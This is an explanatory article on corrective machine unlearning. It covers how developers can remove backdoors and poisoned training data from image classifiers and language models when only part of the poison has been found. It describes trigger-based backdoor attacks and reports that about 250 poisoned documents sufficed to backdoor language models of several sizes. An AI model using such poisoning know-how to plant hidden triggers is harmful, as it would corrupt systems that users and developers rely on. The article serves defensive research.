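# Semi-supervised unlearning and backdoor removal: forgetting when only part of the bad data is labelled

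## What it means to forget from partly labelled data

Machine unlearning removes the effect of particular training data from a trained machine-learning model. The field grew out of privacy law, which gave people a right to have companies delete their data. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) surveys its methods and lists other uses, such as repairing a model after someone has tampered with its training data. Unlike a privacy request, an attack comes with no list of records to delete, so the developer has to search for them and will probably miss some. Semi-supervised unlearning aims to remove the effect of all the bad data when the developer has found only part of it.

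Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied a case of this kind. A developer trains an image classifier on CIFAR10, a standard collection whose training set holds 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. An attacker has already altered 500 of them, turning a few pixels in the bottom right corner white and changing the label to class zero, aeroplanes. Inspecting all 50,000 images by hand costs too much, so the developer's staff check a random tenth. They can expect to find about 50 poisoned images among those 5,000, leaving about 450 among the 45,000 unchecked images.

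### Training, and undoing it

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. For each photograph it gives a probability for every class. A loss function turns the gap between that output and the label into a single number, which is large when the output is wrong. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For a small batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises with each parameter, and then moves every parameter a little the other way:

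θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; batch)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size. The program repeats this update many thousands of times. Deleting a photograph's file afterwards does not change the weights. The photograph's contribution is not stored in any one part of the network, because every batch adjusts the same parameters and each step starts from where the previous one ended.

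The obvious remedy is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted examples, but this takes a great deal of computation for large models. Researchers divide the alternatives into exact and approximate unlearning. Let A(S) be the model trained on a dataset S, D the full training set, F the examples to remove, and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D ∖ F), the model retrained without F. The definition compares distributions because random starting weights and batch order make each training run produce a slightly different model.

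The best-known exact method, SISA, splits the training data into separate shards, trains a submodel on each and combines their outputs. Deleting examples then requires retraining only the submodels whose shards contained them. But *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that exact methods usually need a particular training procedure from the start, so they can't be used on foundation models, which are large, general-purpose and already pretrained.

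Approximate unlearning edits the existing weights and accepts a result that is merely close to the retrained model. One common definition of "close" comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. It requires that for every set of possible models M,

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ M] + δ

and that the same inequality hold with the two probabilities swapped. Smaller ε and δ mean a closer match. Only some approximate methods come with a proof of any such bound.

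One method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the unwanted examples by adding the gradient where training subtracted it, so that the loss on those examples rises. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this to poisoned text summarisers. With about 1,000 detected samples, the procedure takes at most 50 steps, each a tenth the size of a fine-tuning step, and returns to an earlier checkpoint if summary quality on clean text falls below 95 percent of its starting value. These limits are necessary because gradient ascent does not retrace the path training took, and unchecked ascent ruins the model. The method also assumes that raising the loss on poisoned samples will barely affect performance on clean ones.

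### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In the CIFAR10 case, the trigger is the patch of white pixels in the right corner, which makes the model classify a truck as an aeroplane. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) gives a more alarming example, in which a driving system mistakes a stop sign for a green light when the sign carries the attacker's mark. The poisoned CIFAR10 classifier that Goel and colleagues trained was still right on 90.5 percent of test images without the trigger, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor.

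Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. A complete repair lowers that rate and also heals the model, which means restoring the correct answer on affected inputs. If the model now labels the truck with the white corner (the trigger) a frog instead of the attacker's chosen class, the backdoor is gone but the answer is still wrong. Retained performance, which some papers call utility, is how well the model does on everything outside the target of the removal.

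### Terms and symbols

The target data, C, are all the training examples whose effect should go, whether or not anyone has identified them. The identified set, F, is the part of C that the developer has found. Whatever is left of C is missed data, which training treats as ordinary examples. Taking F out of the training set leaves the retain set, and the retain set is contaminated when it still holds missed data. The discovery rate is the identified share of the target data:

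α = |F| / |C|

| Term | Symbol | In the audited CIFAR10 set | Other symbols in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | D | 50,000 images | S_tr, D_tr |
| Target data | C | 500 | S_m, D_c |
| Identified set | F | about 50 | S_f, D_f |
| Missed data | C ∖ F | about 450 | S_m ∖ S_f, D_undiscovered |
| Retain set | D ∖ F | about 49,950 | S_tr ∖ S_f, D_r |
| Discovery rate | α | about 0.1 | γ |

The S symbols come from Goel and colleagues and from *Potion*. The D symbols and the name "discovery rate" come from *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025). *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) writes γ for the same fraction.

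A developer knows D and F but not C, and therefore cannot compute α directly. With a random audit, however, the expected discovery rate is the share of the data that the staff inspected. A random audit also makes the 50 images a fair sample of the 500, which Goel and colleagues assume throughout. Tip-offs and automatic detectors, by contrast, tend to find the conspicuous cases, and a developer can infer little from the number they find about the number they missed. An audit also identifies roughly 4,950 clean images, but Goel and colleagues' formal problem does not use them, since the unlearning procedure receives only the model, the training set and F.

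With α below 1, the usual goal of unlearning no longer matches what the developer wants. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose separate words for the two aims. "Untraining" F means approximating A(D ∖ F), the model trained without those examples. "Unlearning", in their stricter sense, means approximating A(D ∖ C), the model trained without any example of the behaviour that F represents. The two aims coincide when α equals 1. The paper illustrates the difference with a dataset of shapes and a request to forget two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star because few other stars remain. In the audit case, the 450 missed images correspond to the remaining circles.

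Triantafillou and colleagues concede as a weakness of their definition that an incomplete F does not determine C. Fifty images with the same white corner and the same wrong label leave little doubt about the pattern, but a less uniform sample could fit several patterns.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, by contrast, want "machine unlearning" to mean only matching a model retrained without a precisely specified set. They would call most other uses suppression, editing or alignment. They worry that using the term loosely hides the difference between a model that has stopped giving certain answers and one that the data no longer influences. The worry is well founded, but their standard is wrong for the audit case if F is the specified set. A procedure that perfectly imitated retraining on the contaminated 49,950 images would pass even though the model kept the backdoor. The target C is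 still a definite set of 500 files, so the model retrained without them is well defined, even though the developer cannot build it. Repairing a model from a partial list of corrupted data is called corrective unlearning.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The audit is a case of missed targets because F contains only bad data but leaves out some of C. Most work on incomplete identification deals with this case.

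The opposite error is a false alarm, a harmless example that ends up in F. A careful human audit will produce few of these, but an automatic filter may produce many. Suppose a filter flags 100 images, of which 50 are poisoned. It has found as much of the target as the audit did, but the unlearning procedure will also try to erase 50 good photographs, which reduces retained performance. The formula for α must then count only the flagged images that belong to C. In detection terms, α is the filter's recall, and false alarms lower its precision. Loosening a filter usually raises recall and lowers precision, so in practice the two errors occur together. Goel and colleagues mention wrongly flagged samples as a further complication but leave them out of their experiments.

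Sometimes the developer has a trigger or a description but no examples, so the discovery rate is zero. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a defence for this case called Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs an approximate trigger, stamps it on clean images and fine-tunes the model on them with their correct labels. With language models, examples are often unavailable because few people outside the developer see the full pretraining text. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) therefore sets out to build a synthetic forget set for a whole domain of knowledge. Privacy is another reason to work without examples, since an organisation that stores sensitive records in order to unlearn them later may leak them in the meantime. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* proposes a "partially-blind" method that uses auxiliary information instead of the records.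 This case can overlap with missed targets, because staff who notice the white corner in all 50 images have a trigger as well as examples and can search the other 45,000 images for it. They cannot do this if the trigger is imperceptible.

In the fourth situation, "labelled" has a different meaning and refers to the class labels used in training. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning From Weakly Supervised Learning*, consider models trained on data with vague or unreliable class labels. A photograph might carry a set of candidate labels, say cat, fox and dog, of which only one is right, or a single label that may be wrong. The developer knows exactly which photographs to forget, but not for certain what they show. *Adversarial Mixup Unlearning* (2025) uses "semi-supervised" for a similar case, in which the original model was trained on data with most class labels missing. In both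 cases the list of examples to forget is complete, so the problem of missed data does not arise.

### The name, and how far the analogy holds

Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), is a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen examples to chosen parts of the network. In 2025, its developers began using the term "semi-supervised robust unlearning". "Semi-supervised" here means that the list of data to forget is incomplete, and "robust" means that the lost ability does not return after a little further training. They credited *Potion* with addressing the same kind of problem earlier, for backdoors, and said they were interested in removing broader capabilities.

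The name comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Adding thousands of unlabelled photographs to a handful labelled "cat" or "dog" can produce a better classifier than the handful alone, because the unlabelled photographs show how the images group together. In unlearning, the label is membership of C, and F contains a few examples known to have it. Both problems depend on a resemblance between the labelled and unlabelled examples. If a contractor had mislabelled 500 photographs at random, the 50 that the audit caught would not help identify the other 450.

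The analogy with semi-supervised learning fails when the unlabelled examples are ignored. A programmer who distrusts them in semi-supervised learning can leave them out and lose only their potential benefit. In unlearning, the bad examples that nobody labelled have already shaped the model. Many methods also finish by training on the retain set to repair the damage from forgetting. The retain set still contains the missed examples, so the model learns them again.

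### Removing a backdoor and removing a capability

A backdoor ties one feature of the input, the trigger, to one wrong output. A few hundred planted examples can create it, and nothing else the model does depends on it. Removing it should improve the model, and the repair can be tested on photographs that contain the trigger, because each has a correct answer.

The data behind a capability such as knowledge of virology has no such clear boundary. It includes textbooks, news reports and research papers, and it overlaps with ordinary biology that the developer wants to keep. Even a reader with unlimited time could not list the target data without first making a policy decision about what the model should forget. Yoon and colleagues give the example of bomb-making: should a model lose only the step-by-step instructions, or the broadly relevant chemistry too? Their objection to calling this "unlearning"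 is therefore stronger for capabilities than for backdoors, where C is unknown but well defined.

Success is also harder to establish. In another of their examples, a developer must remove the effect of unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. A model that fails on those problems may still reason better because it was trained on the solutions, and a test limited to the original problems would not detect this.

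It is unclear whether methods designed to remove backdoors can also remove capabilities. Alex Cloud, the first author of *Gradient Routing*, posting online as cloud, suspected that edits made after training will not robustly remove an ability that the training objective strongly rewards, because it is "too deeply ingrained" by then. Cloud also acknowledged that there was too little evidence to settle the question, and wanted more comparisons with recent methods designed for imperfect labels.

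## Why retraining fails when some of the bad data is missed

Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by how closely its result resembles a model retrained without the unwanted examples. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but researchers agree that it works for privacy requests. Goel and colleagues argued in 2024 that it fails when some of the bad data has not been found. They therefore defined corrective unlearning so that success does not depend on resembling a retrained model.

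### Two measures of success

The definition starts from the affected inputs, which are all the inputs on which the manipulation leads the model astray. In the CIFAR10 audit these are all images with the white corner, including new ones that were never in the training set. Let T be the set of affected inputs and f the repaired model that the unlearning procedure returns. For a test image x with correct label y, the two measures are:

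corrected accuracy(α) = Pr[f(x) = y | x ∈ T]

retained accuracy(α) = Pr[f(x) = y | x ∉ T]

Both vary with the discovery rate because f depends on how much of the target data F contains. A better procedure makes them rise faster as α grows. The benchmark for both is A(D ∖ C), the model retrained without any of the target data. Goel and colleagues suggest comparing procedures by the smallest α at which corrected accuracy reaches a set fraction of that model's score, such as nine-tenths.

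Corrected accuracy measures how well unlearning repairs the damage done by bad data. Unlearning methods built for privacy aren't designed to repair the model, and some deliberately push it towards random guesses on the forgotten records. Some loss of accuracy is acceptable in privacy unlearning because the deleted data was good. Deleting wrong data should improve the model, and because that data isn't confidential, the developer doesn't need a guarantee that every trace of it is gone.

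The definition assumes that someone can identify the affected inputs. That is easy when the attack uses a trigger, but harder when an attacker wants one particular image misclassified and hides which one. Other attackers try to lower accuracy on all inputs, which leaves no unaffected inputs to measure. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may need a different formulation.

### The argument against retraining

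Retraining became the standard for unlearning because of privacy requests, where F and C are the same set. In that case, a model retrained on D ∖ F has never been trained on any of the data to be forgotten, and the only remaining problem is how to get a similar model with less compute.

When data is corrupted, the identified set F is usually smaller than the full corrupted set C. The retain set therefore still contains corrupted examples, and retraining on it fits their wrong labels along with the correct ones.

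The next premise, that the missed examples are enough to produce the harmful behaviour by themselves, needs evidence. Retraining after the audit would help a little if the 450 missed poisoned images had a tenth less effect than all 500, but it achieves nothing if they install the backdoor just as firmly. In that case, methods that imitate retraining also fail, as does the exact method SISA, which leaves the missed images in their shards. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* accepts that a naively retrained model is not a gold standard here, and adds that the problem gets harder as the discovery rate falls.

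The argument applies only to retraining with the original algorithm on all the data outside F. A developer could instead choose a training method that tolerates bad data, though Goel and colleagues warn that making a model less sensitive to rare examples can harm accuracy and fairness. The developer could also use the 50 known images to search for the other 450, which makes unlearning a statistical problem as well as a computational one.

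### What the benchmark found

Goel and colleagues tested the premise on three image collections: CIFAR10, the 100-class CIFAR100, and PCam, a set of lymph node scans labelled by whether cancer has spread there. They planted the white-corner backdoor in 1 percent of the training images. In a separate experiment on the two CIFAR sets, they swapped labels between two classes for half the images in each, as might happen when annotators misread their instructions. The classes were cats and dogs in CIFAR10 and maples and oaks in CIFAR100. The swaps affected 1 percent of CIFAR100 but 10 percent of CIFAR10, where smaller shares gave less clear results.

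For each manipulation, they varied the discovery rate from 10 to 100 percent in steps of ten, drew F at random from the target data, and ran every method three times. They measured corrected accuracy on unseen test images.

Retraining gave the best corrected accuracy when all the target data was identified, as expected. It brought no improvement on the backdoor when less than 80 percent of the poisoned images were identified, but its results on the swapped labels improved steadily as more of the bad data was found.

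The difference is probably that the remaining data contain counterexamples to the wrong labels but none to the trigger. Half of the 5,000 cats in CIFAR10 are labelled "dog", so the evidence about cats is evenly split at first. Finding and removing half of the mislabelled cats leaves 1,250 of them against 2,500 correctly labelled ones, and each further discovery increases the correct share. In contrast, every remaining image with the planted white corner is labelled "aeroplane", whether 450 remain (at a discovery rate of 10 percent) or 150 (at 70 percent).

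A little arithmetic shows how demanding the 80 percent figure is. If the developer finds 400 of the 500 poisoned images, 100 remain among 49,600, or 0.2 percent of the data. Goel and colleagues also ran the experiment with only 100 poisoned images from the start, and the backdoor still took hold. More generally, suppose that k poisoned examples are enough to install a backdoor. Retraining can then work only if fewer than k remain:

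(1 − α)|C| < k, or equivalently α > 1 − k/|C|

If k is 100, the discovery rate must exceed 80 percent when the attacker planted 500 images and 90 percent when the attacker planted 1,000. The true k may be lower, which would raise both thresholds. Even with 500 planted images, a random audit would have to cover more than 40,000 of the 50,000 images before retraining could be expected to help.

### Why the cheaper methods fail too

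Goel and colleagues ran three other methods that train on the retain set. The table shows how each one treats each part of the data, its average change in retained accuracy on the CIFAR10 backdoor across all discovery rates, and its average running time.

| Method | Identified set | Retain set | Retained accuracy, percentage points | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Left out | Trains a new model | +0.75 | 50 |
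| Fine-tuning | Left out | Continues training the old model | +0.97 | 11 |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the old answers | Imitates the old model and fits the labels | +0.69 | 17 |
| Bad Teacher | Imitates an untrained network | Imitates the old model | +0.29 | 33 |

All four slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer who checked only that figure would think each repair had gone well.

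Fine-tuning relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from examples that no longer appear in training. But the missed poisoned images stay in the retain set, so the backdoor continues to appear. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned for 1,000 steps with 512 images per batch. When only 10 percent of the poisoned images have been discovered, a batch contains four to five missed ones on average, and the model trains on each of them about ten times, which reinforces the backdoor.

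SCRUB alternates between forgetting steps, which push the model away from its old answers on F, and preservation steps, which train it on the retain set. The preservation steps also use distillation, meaning that they train the model to reproduce the outputs of another model, in this case the original one with the backdoor. They therefore train the model to classify a missed image of a truck as "aeroplane", because that is both the label in the file and the original model's output. Goel and colleagues used forgetting steps only in the first 200 of 1,000 steps, as recommended for SCRUB, so the other 800 were all preservation.

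SCRUB's forgetting steps also move the model away from the wrong label without indicating the right one. They make "aeroplane" less likely for a truck with a white corner, but they don't favour "truck" over the other eight classes. PCam has only two classes, so moving away from the wrong one means moving towards the right one. Goel and colleagues predicted that SCRUB would do better there, and it did, even when much of the poisoned data remained unidentified. Retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher still did poorly on PCam until most of the poisoned data had been found.

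SCRUB also trained on missed poison on PCam, but its forgetting steps outweighed the effect there, so contamination alone cannot fully explain its poor result on CIFAR10. Corrected accuracy on CIFAR10 counts all wrong answers the same, so it does not distinguish between SCRUB leaving the backdoor intact and SCRUB replacing "aeroplane" with another wrong class.

Bad Teacher trains the model to copy a randomly initialised network on F and the original model on the retain set. Goel and colleagues attribute its poor results to the random network, whose answers are meaningless rather than correct. Copying the original model also causes trouble, because the retain set includes the missed images, and on each of them the original model gives the backdoored answer.

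The settings for these methods are also hard to choose. A developer who doesn't know the correct labels cannot measure corrected accuracy, and a backdoor barely changes overall accuracy. Goel and colleagues therefore chose settings by averaging validation accuracy with the share of F on which the model changed its answer. This is practical, but the score rewards a change to any other class, correct or not, and tests only images that the developer has already found. They also found that the choice of test images matters. With the smallest sets of swapped labels, accuracy on new cats and dogs hardly fell, but after unlearning the models still gave wrong answers on the mislabelled training images.

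Only one method in the benchmark, selective synaptic dampening, removed the backdoor at a discovery rate of 10 percent. It weakens selected weights and does no further training on the retain set.

### The number of missed examples matters more than their share

A hundred images is still 0.2 percent of CIFAR10, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a similarly small number of poisoned documents can affect language models trained on far larger datasets. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, increasing the amount of text in line with model size. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger.

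The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Similarly, in fine-tuning experiments on two existing chat models, the attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

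Souly and colleagues studied how backdoors get in, not how to remove them, but their result implies that partial clean-up can fail if enough poisoned documents remain, even when they are a tiny percentage of a large corpus. Suppose that 1,000 poisoned documents have entered a corpus and that 250 are enough for a backdoor. A filter that catches three-quarters of the poisoned documents would leave 250, so the attack would still work after retraining, however much clean text the corpus contains.

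Poisoned documents are also harder to find in a larger corpus. A developer who inspected a random 1 percent of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents would find two or three of them on average. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that 1 percent would be about 2.6 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text.

This result may not hold in other cases. The experiments covered a few narrow behaviours, and a more complex one might need more poisoned examples. The largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. They also found that long further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into training. A developer with a large supply of trustworthy text may therefore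 have a better chance of removing a backdoor than the number of poisoned examples alone suggests, but a contaminated retain set does not provide that supply.

### When all the poison is known

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether ordinary unlearning methods work when they have a complete list of the bad data. They gave eight approximate methods every poisoned example, so that α was 1 and the retain set was clean. Each method could use up to a tenth of the computation spent on the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR10 and on GPT-2, a small language model, which they fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

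No method consistently matched retraining. The results depended heavily on the attack, and the methods did best against poison designed to lower accuracy on all images. The table shows the CIFAR10 classifier's test accuracy, in percent, after the longest unlearning runs.

| | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.7 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 87.7 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
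| SCRUB | 85.5 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 71.2 | 72.7 | 63.8 |
| Retraining the last three layers | 49.9 | 50.7 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Retraining the whole model | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning all layers recovered at least four-fifths of the lost accuracy, much more than the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance level for ten classes. The two methods that changed only the last layers left the classifier less accurate than it was after the attack.

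Fine-tuning did much worse against targeted poison, which aims to have particular test images misclassified. It preserved accuracy on other images but did little or nothing to undo the attack. Gradient ascent removed some of the targeted poison from the image classifier but lowered test accuracy by well over 10 percent. The attack failed on about 70 percent of the images that Pawelczyk and colleagues chose as targets, so the evidence comes from the rest. They also planted a backdoor with a trigger word in GPT-2, and none of the methods they tried removed it.

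Their fourth kind of poison works as a tracer. They added random noise ξ, with standard deviation σ, to some training images and kept a record of it. The noise has no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour, but training leaves a faint imprint of it in the weights. To look for the imprint, they took the original image without noise and computed g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They then calculated

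I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

which measures how closely the gradient lines up with the noise. If the model has never encountered the noise, I averages zero over many images. In one run with 750 such images, the average was 0.346 away from zero before unlearning and 0.234 away afterwards, so about two-thirds of the imprint remained. The method in that run was fine-tuning with random noise added to each update. A standard privacy test, which uses a model's loss to guess whether an example was in its training data, had suggested that most of the eight methods worked well.

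The tracer is strong evidence that these methods do not erase data completely. Incomplete erasure matters less for corrective unlearning, where a harmless imprint is acceptable as long as the model gives the right answers. The failures on targeted and backdoor poison are more serious for a developer repairing a model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poison moves the weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a method with a limited budget cannot fully reverse the shift. They found this larger shift in a linear classifier trained on features from an image network. The second is that poison moves the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the updates from clean examples. If so, even prolonged training on clean data would hardly reverse the shift, and an unlearning method would need gradients from the poisoned examples.

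They tested the second explanation on a linear model with artificial data and found that the two directions were almost perpendicular, as predicted. But that test used poison that lowers overall accuracy, and fine-tuning the CIFAR10 classifier on clean images repaired most of the damage from the same kind of attack, so the explanation may not fully apply to deep networks. If it does hold for backdoors, a developer with a partial list will have trouble computing those gradients because they have few poisoned examples.

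A later comparison, *MUBox* (2025), also assumed that the developer had found all the poison, and again the results varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. On CIFAR10 images with deliberately wrong labels, a method that pushes many of the model's weights towards zero best balanced forgetting and accuracy. Another method, PGU, maintained test accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000. A developer who has a complete list of the poison and the resources to retrain should therefore retrain. Without those resources, the developer would have to test any method that needs less computation against the particular attack, since success on one kind of poison is weak evidence of success on another.

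## Weakening the weights tied to the identified examples

Selective synaptic dampening was the only method in the benchmark that removed the CIFAR10 backdoor when just a tenth of the poisoned images had been identified. It computes gradients only to measure how much each weight matters to a set of images, then shrinks some of the weights once. It never trains on the retain set, so the model cannot relearn the backdoor from the poisoned images that were missed and left in it.

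The method still has to remove the backdoor, even though the developer has identified only 50 of the 500 images that planted it. This can work if the model uses the same weights for all 500. Every poisoned image has the same white corner and the same label, "aeroplane", so the weights that connect the corner to the label in the 50 identified images probably also connect them in the other 450, and in any new photograph with the white corner.

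In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) designed the method for privacy requests, where F is complete. They reasoned that large networks memorise some of their training examples and that certain weights specialise in them. For example, a network learns to recognise people in photographs from many images, but learns to recognise Jane Smith from only a few. Shrinking the specialised weights should remove its ability to recognise Jane Smith and preserve its ability to recognise people in general.

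### Choosing and shrinking the weights

Dampening starts by estimating the importance of each weight for a set of examples S:

I_i(S) = average over (x, y) in S of (∂ log p(y | x; θ) / ∂θ_i)²

Here θ_i is the i-th weight and p(y | x; θ) is the probability the model gives the label y in the file. The importance is high if a small change in the weight would greatly change that probability. These values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a standard statistical measure of how sensitive a model is to its parameters. Foster and colleagues use the diagonal in place of the second derivative of the loss because it needs only first derivatives, which take much less computation.

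The program computes each weight's importance for the identified set F and for the full training set D. A crude method would set every weight with any importance for F to zero. That would ruin the model, because most weights matter at least slightly to almost any image. Dampening therefore uses the ratio

r_i = I_i(F) / I_i(D)

and changes a weight only if its ratio exceeds a threshold τ (written α in the original paper). It multiplies each selected weight by a shrinking factor:

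θ_i ← θ_i × min(λ / r_i, 1)

The setting λ controls the strength of the edit, and a smaller λ shrinks the weights more. The minimum ensures that no weight grows.

Suppose τ is 10 and λ is 1. A weight has an importance of 8.0 for the identified images and 0.01 for all the data, so its ratio is 800. Dampening divides the weight by 800, which turns a value of 0.4 into 0.0005. Another weight has importances of 0.02 and 0.01, so its ratio is only 2. Dampening doesn't change it, even though it matters twice as much to the poisoned images as to the average image.

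An earlier version of the rule set every weight above the threshold to zero. Foster and colleagues rejected it because it treated a weight just above the threshold the same as one that mattered almost exclusively to F. Their final rule still has a jump at the threshold. With these settings, a weight with a ratio of 9.9 keeps its value, while one with a ratio of 10.1 loses nine-tenths of it. Setting λ equal to τ would remove the jump.

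The importances for D are averaged over all 50,000 images, including the 450 missed poisoned ones. Schoepf and colleagues explain that these missed images usually do not protect the backdoor, because they are less than 1 percent of the data and have little influence on the average. A weight that serves only the trigger therefore still has a much higher importance for F than for D. The missed images would protect the backdoor more if the attacker had poisoned a large share of the data.

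Foster and colleagues compute importances on D rather than the retain set for convenience. A developer can compute them for D once, store them and delete the data, whereas importances for the retain set would change with every request. The two sets of importances are almost identical when F is small. Using D also means that a developer with a partial list doesn't have to decide which of the remaining images are clean.

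When Foster and colleagues made a ResNet18 classifier forget the rockets in CIFAR100, dampening changed only 1.7 percent of the weights. They used a threshold of 10 and a strength of 1 for all their CIFAR experiments with this network, and *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the same values when it runs dampening as a baseline. For a collection of celebrity faces, which resemble one another more than CIFAR classes do, Foster and colleagues chose a threshold of 50 and a strength of 0.1. They warn that the method has no mathematical guarantee and that, without a repair step, repeated forgetting requests will eventually degrade the model.

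### What dampening removed, and what it cost

In the 2024 benchmark, dampening restored correct answers on test images with the white corner when the developer had found 10 percent of the poisoned images. Goel and colleagues found that the repaired model also classified the poisoned training images correctly, so dampening had done more than stop it from answering "aeroplane". The procedure took less than two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. Dampening also worked on the PCam scans when the developer had found only a small share of the poisoned ones.

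Weakening these weights also reduced accuracy on ordinary images. With 500 poisoned images, averaged over all discovery rates, retained accuracy fell by 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 3.25 on CIFAR100. The CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy dropped from 90.5 percent to about 81.6 percent, which nearly doubled its error rate.

When labels were swapped, dampening never raised accuracy on cats and dogs or on maples and oaks above the original model's, and it lowered retained accuracy by 1.63 points on CIFAR10 and 5.43 points on CIFAR100.

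Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends on a few weights, while confusion between two classes is spread over many. To check, they plotted the importance ratios of all the weights. The backdoored model had a few outliers with ratios around 800, but no weight in the model with swapped labels reached 200. Dampening can weaken the outliers without changing much else. If no small group of weights stands out, dampening must either leave the confusion in place or damage weights the model needs for other images.

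The plots fit this explanation but do not prove it, since Goel and colleagues did not test the effect of changing only the outliers. The amount of bad data may also have affected the ratios. On CIFAR10 the swapped labels covered ten times as many images as the backdoor, and a more common pattern has a higher importance for the whole dataset. But the amount of bad data cannot fully explain the results, because the two manipulations were equally common on CIFAR100 and dampening failed on the swapped labels there too. An older backdoor defence that prunes a small number of weights also supports the idea that few weights are responsible.

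Goel and colleagues tried ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1,000,000, each with five strengths, and picked the best of the 50 combinations separately for every discovery rate. Only some combinations removed the backdoor. At a discovery rate of 50 percent, few of the combinations that preserved the most accuracy removed it. A developer would have to find one that did both without being able to measure corrected accuracy.

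Dampening is also unreliable with very few examples. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) used it to make image classifiers forget a whole class from only some of its images. With settings that worked for the full class, dampening lost up to 86 points of retained accuracy on some classes. The threshold doesn't limit how many weights change, so a poor estimate of their importance from a handful of images can select far too many. Choosing a new threshold for each number of images, with help from a retrained model, did not solve the problem. The paper's own method, also called UnAct, weakens a fixed share of the network's most active units and stayed within 2.5 points of retraining on the same network. The paper did not test it on poison, but a developer with five poisoned images has the same difficulty estimating importances.

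### Potion: a steadier estimate

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup returned to the problem in 2024 with Potion, which keeps the dampening rule but measures importance and chooses the threshold differently.

They suspected that most of the lost accuracy came from errors in the denominator of the ratio. The weight in the earlier example had importances of 0.02 for F and 0.01 for D. If the estimate for D were mistakenly 0.0001, the ratio would rise from 2 to 200, and dampening would almost erase a weight that ordinary images need. Such errors do the most harm when many estimates are close to zero.

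Potion measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the network's output. Let z(x; θ) be the list of numbers that the network outputs for image x, and ‖z‖ the length of that list as a vector. The importance is then

Ω_i(S) = average over x in S of |∂‖z(x; θ)‖ / ∂θ_i|

This formula needs no labels. An earlier variant of dampening used the squared length, ‖z‖², instead. By the chain rule,

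∂‖z‖² / ∂θ_i = 2‖z‖ × ∂‖z‖ / ∂θ_i

so squaring multiplies each image's contribution by the length of its output, which makes the importances more extreme. In a small simulation with random outputs, Schoepf and colleagues found that the plain length produced fewer extreme values than its square, cube or square root.

### Potion: when to stop

Goel and colleagues chose settings using a score that counts every changed answer on F as a success. Schoepf and colleagues found that this score can reward settings that harm the model, because some poisoned images already belonged to the attacker's target class and so have correct labels. About a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR10 images are real aeroplanes, and the score counts it as a success when the model stops classifying them as aeroplanes.

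Accuracy on the retain set is misleading too. When a repair succeeds, the model classifies a missed image of a truck as "truck", but its label in the retain set is still "aeroplane". The improvement therefore lowers measured accuracy, and the developer cannot distinguish this drop from real damage.

Potion avoids both problems by looking only at the identified poison. It fixes the strength λ at 1 and begins with a threshold so high that few weights change. It then lowers the threshold in small steps, applies each edit to the original model and checks how often the result still gives the planted label on F. The search stops once

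accuracy on F after the edit ≤ ρ × accuracy on F before the edit

where both accuracies count the planted labels as correct, and ρ is 20 percent.

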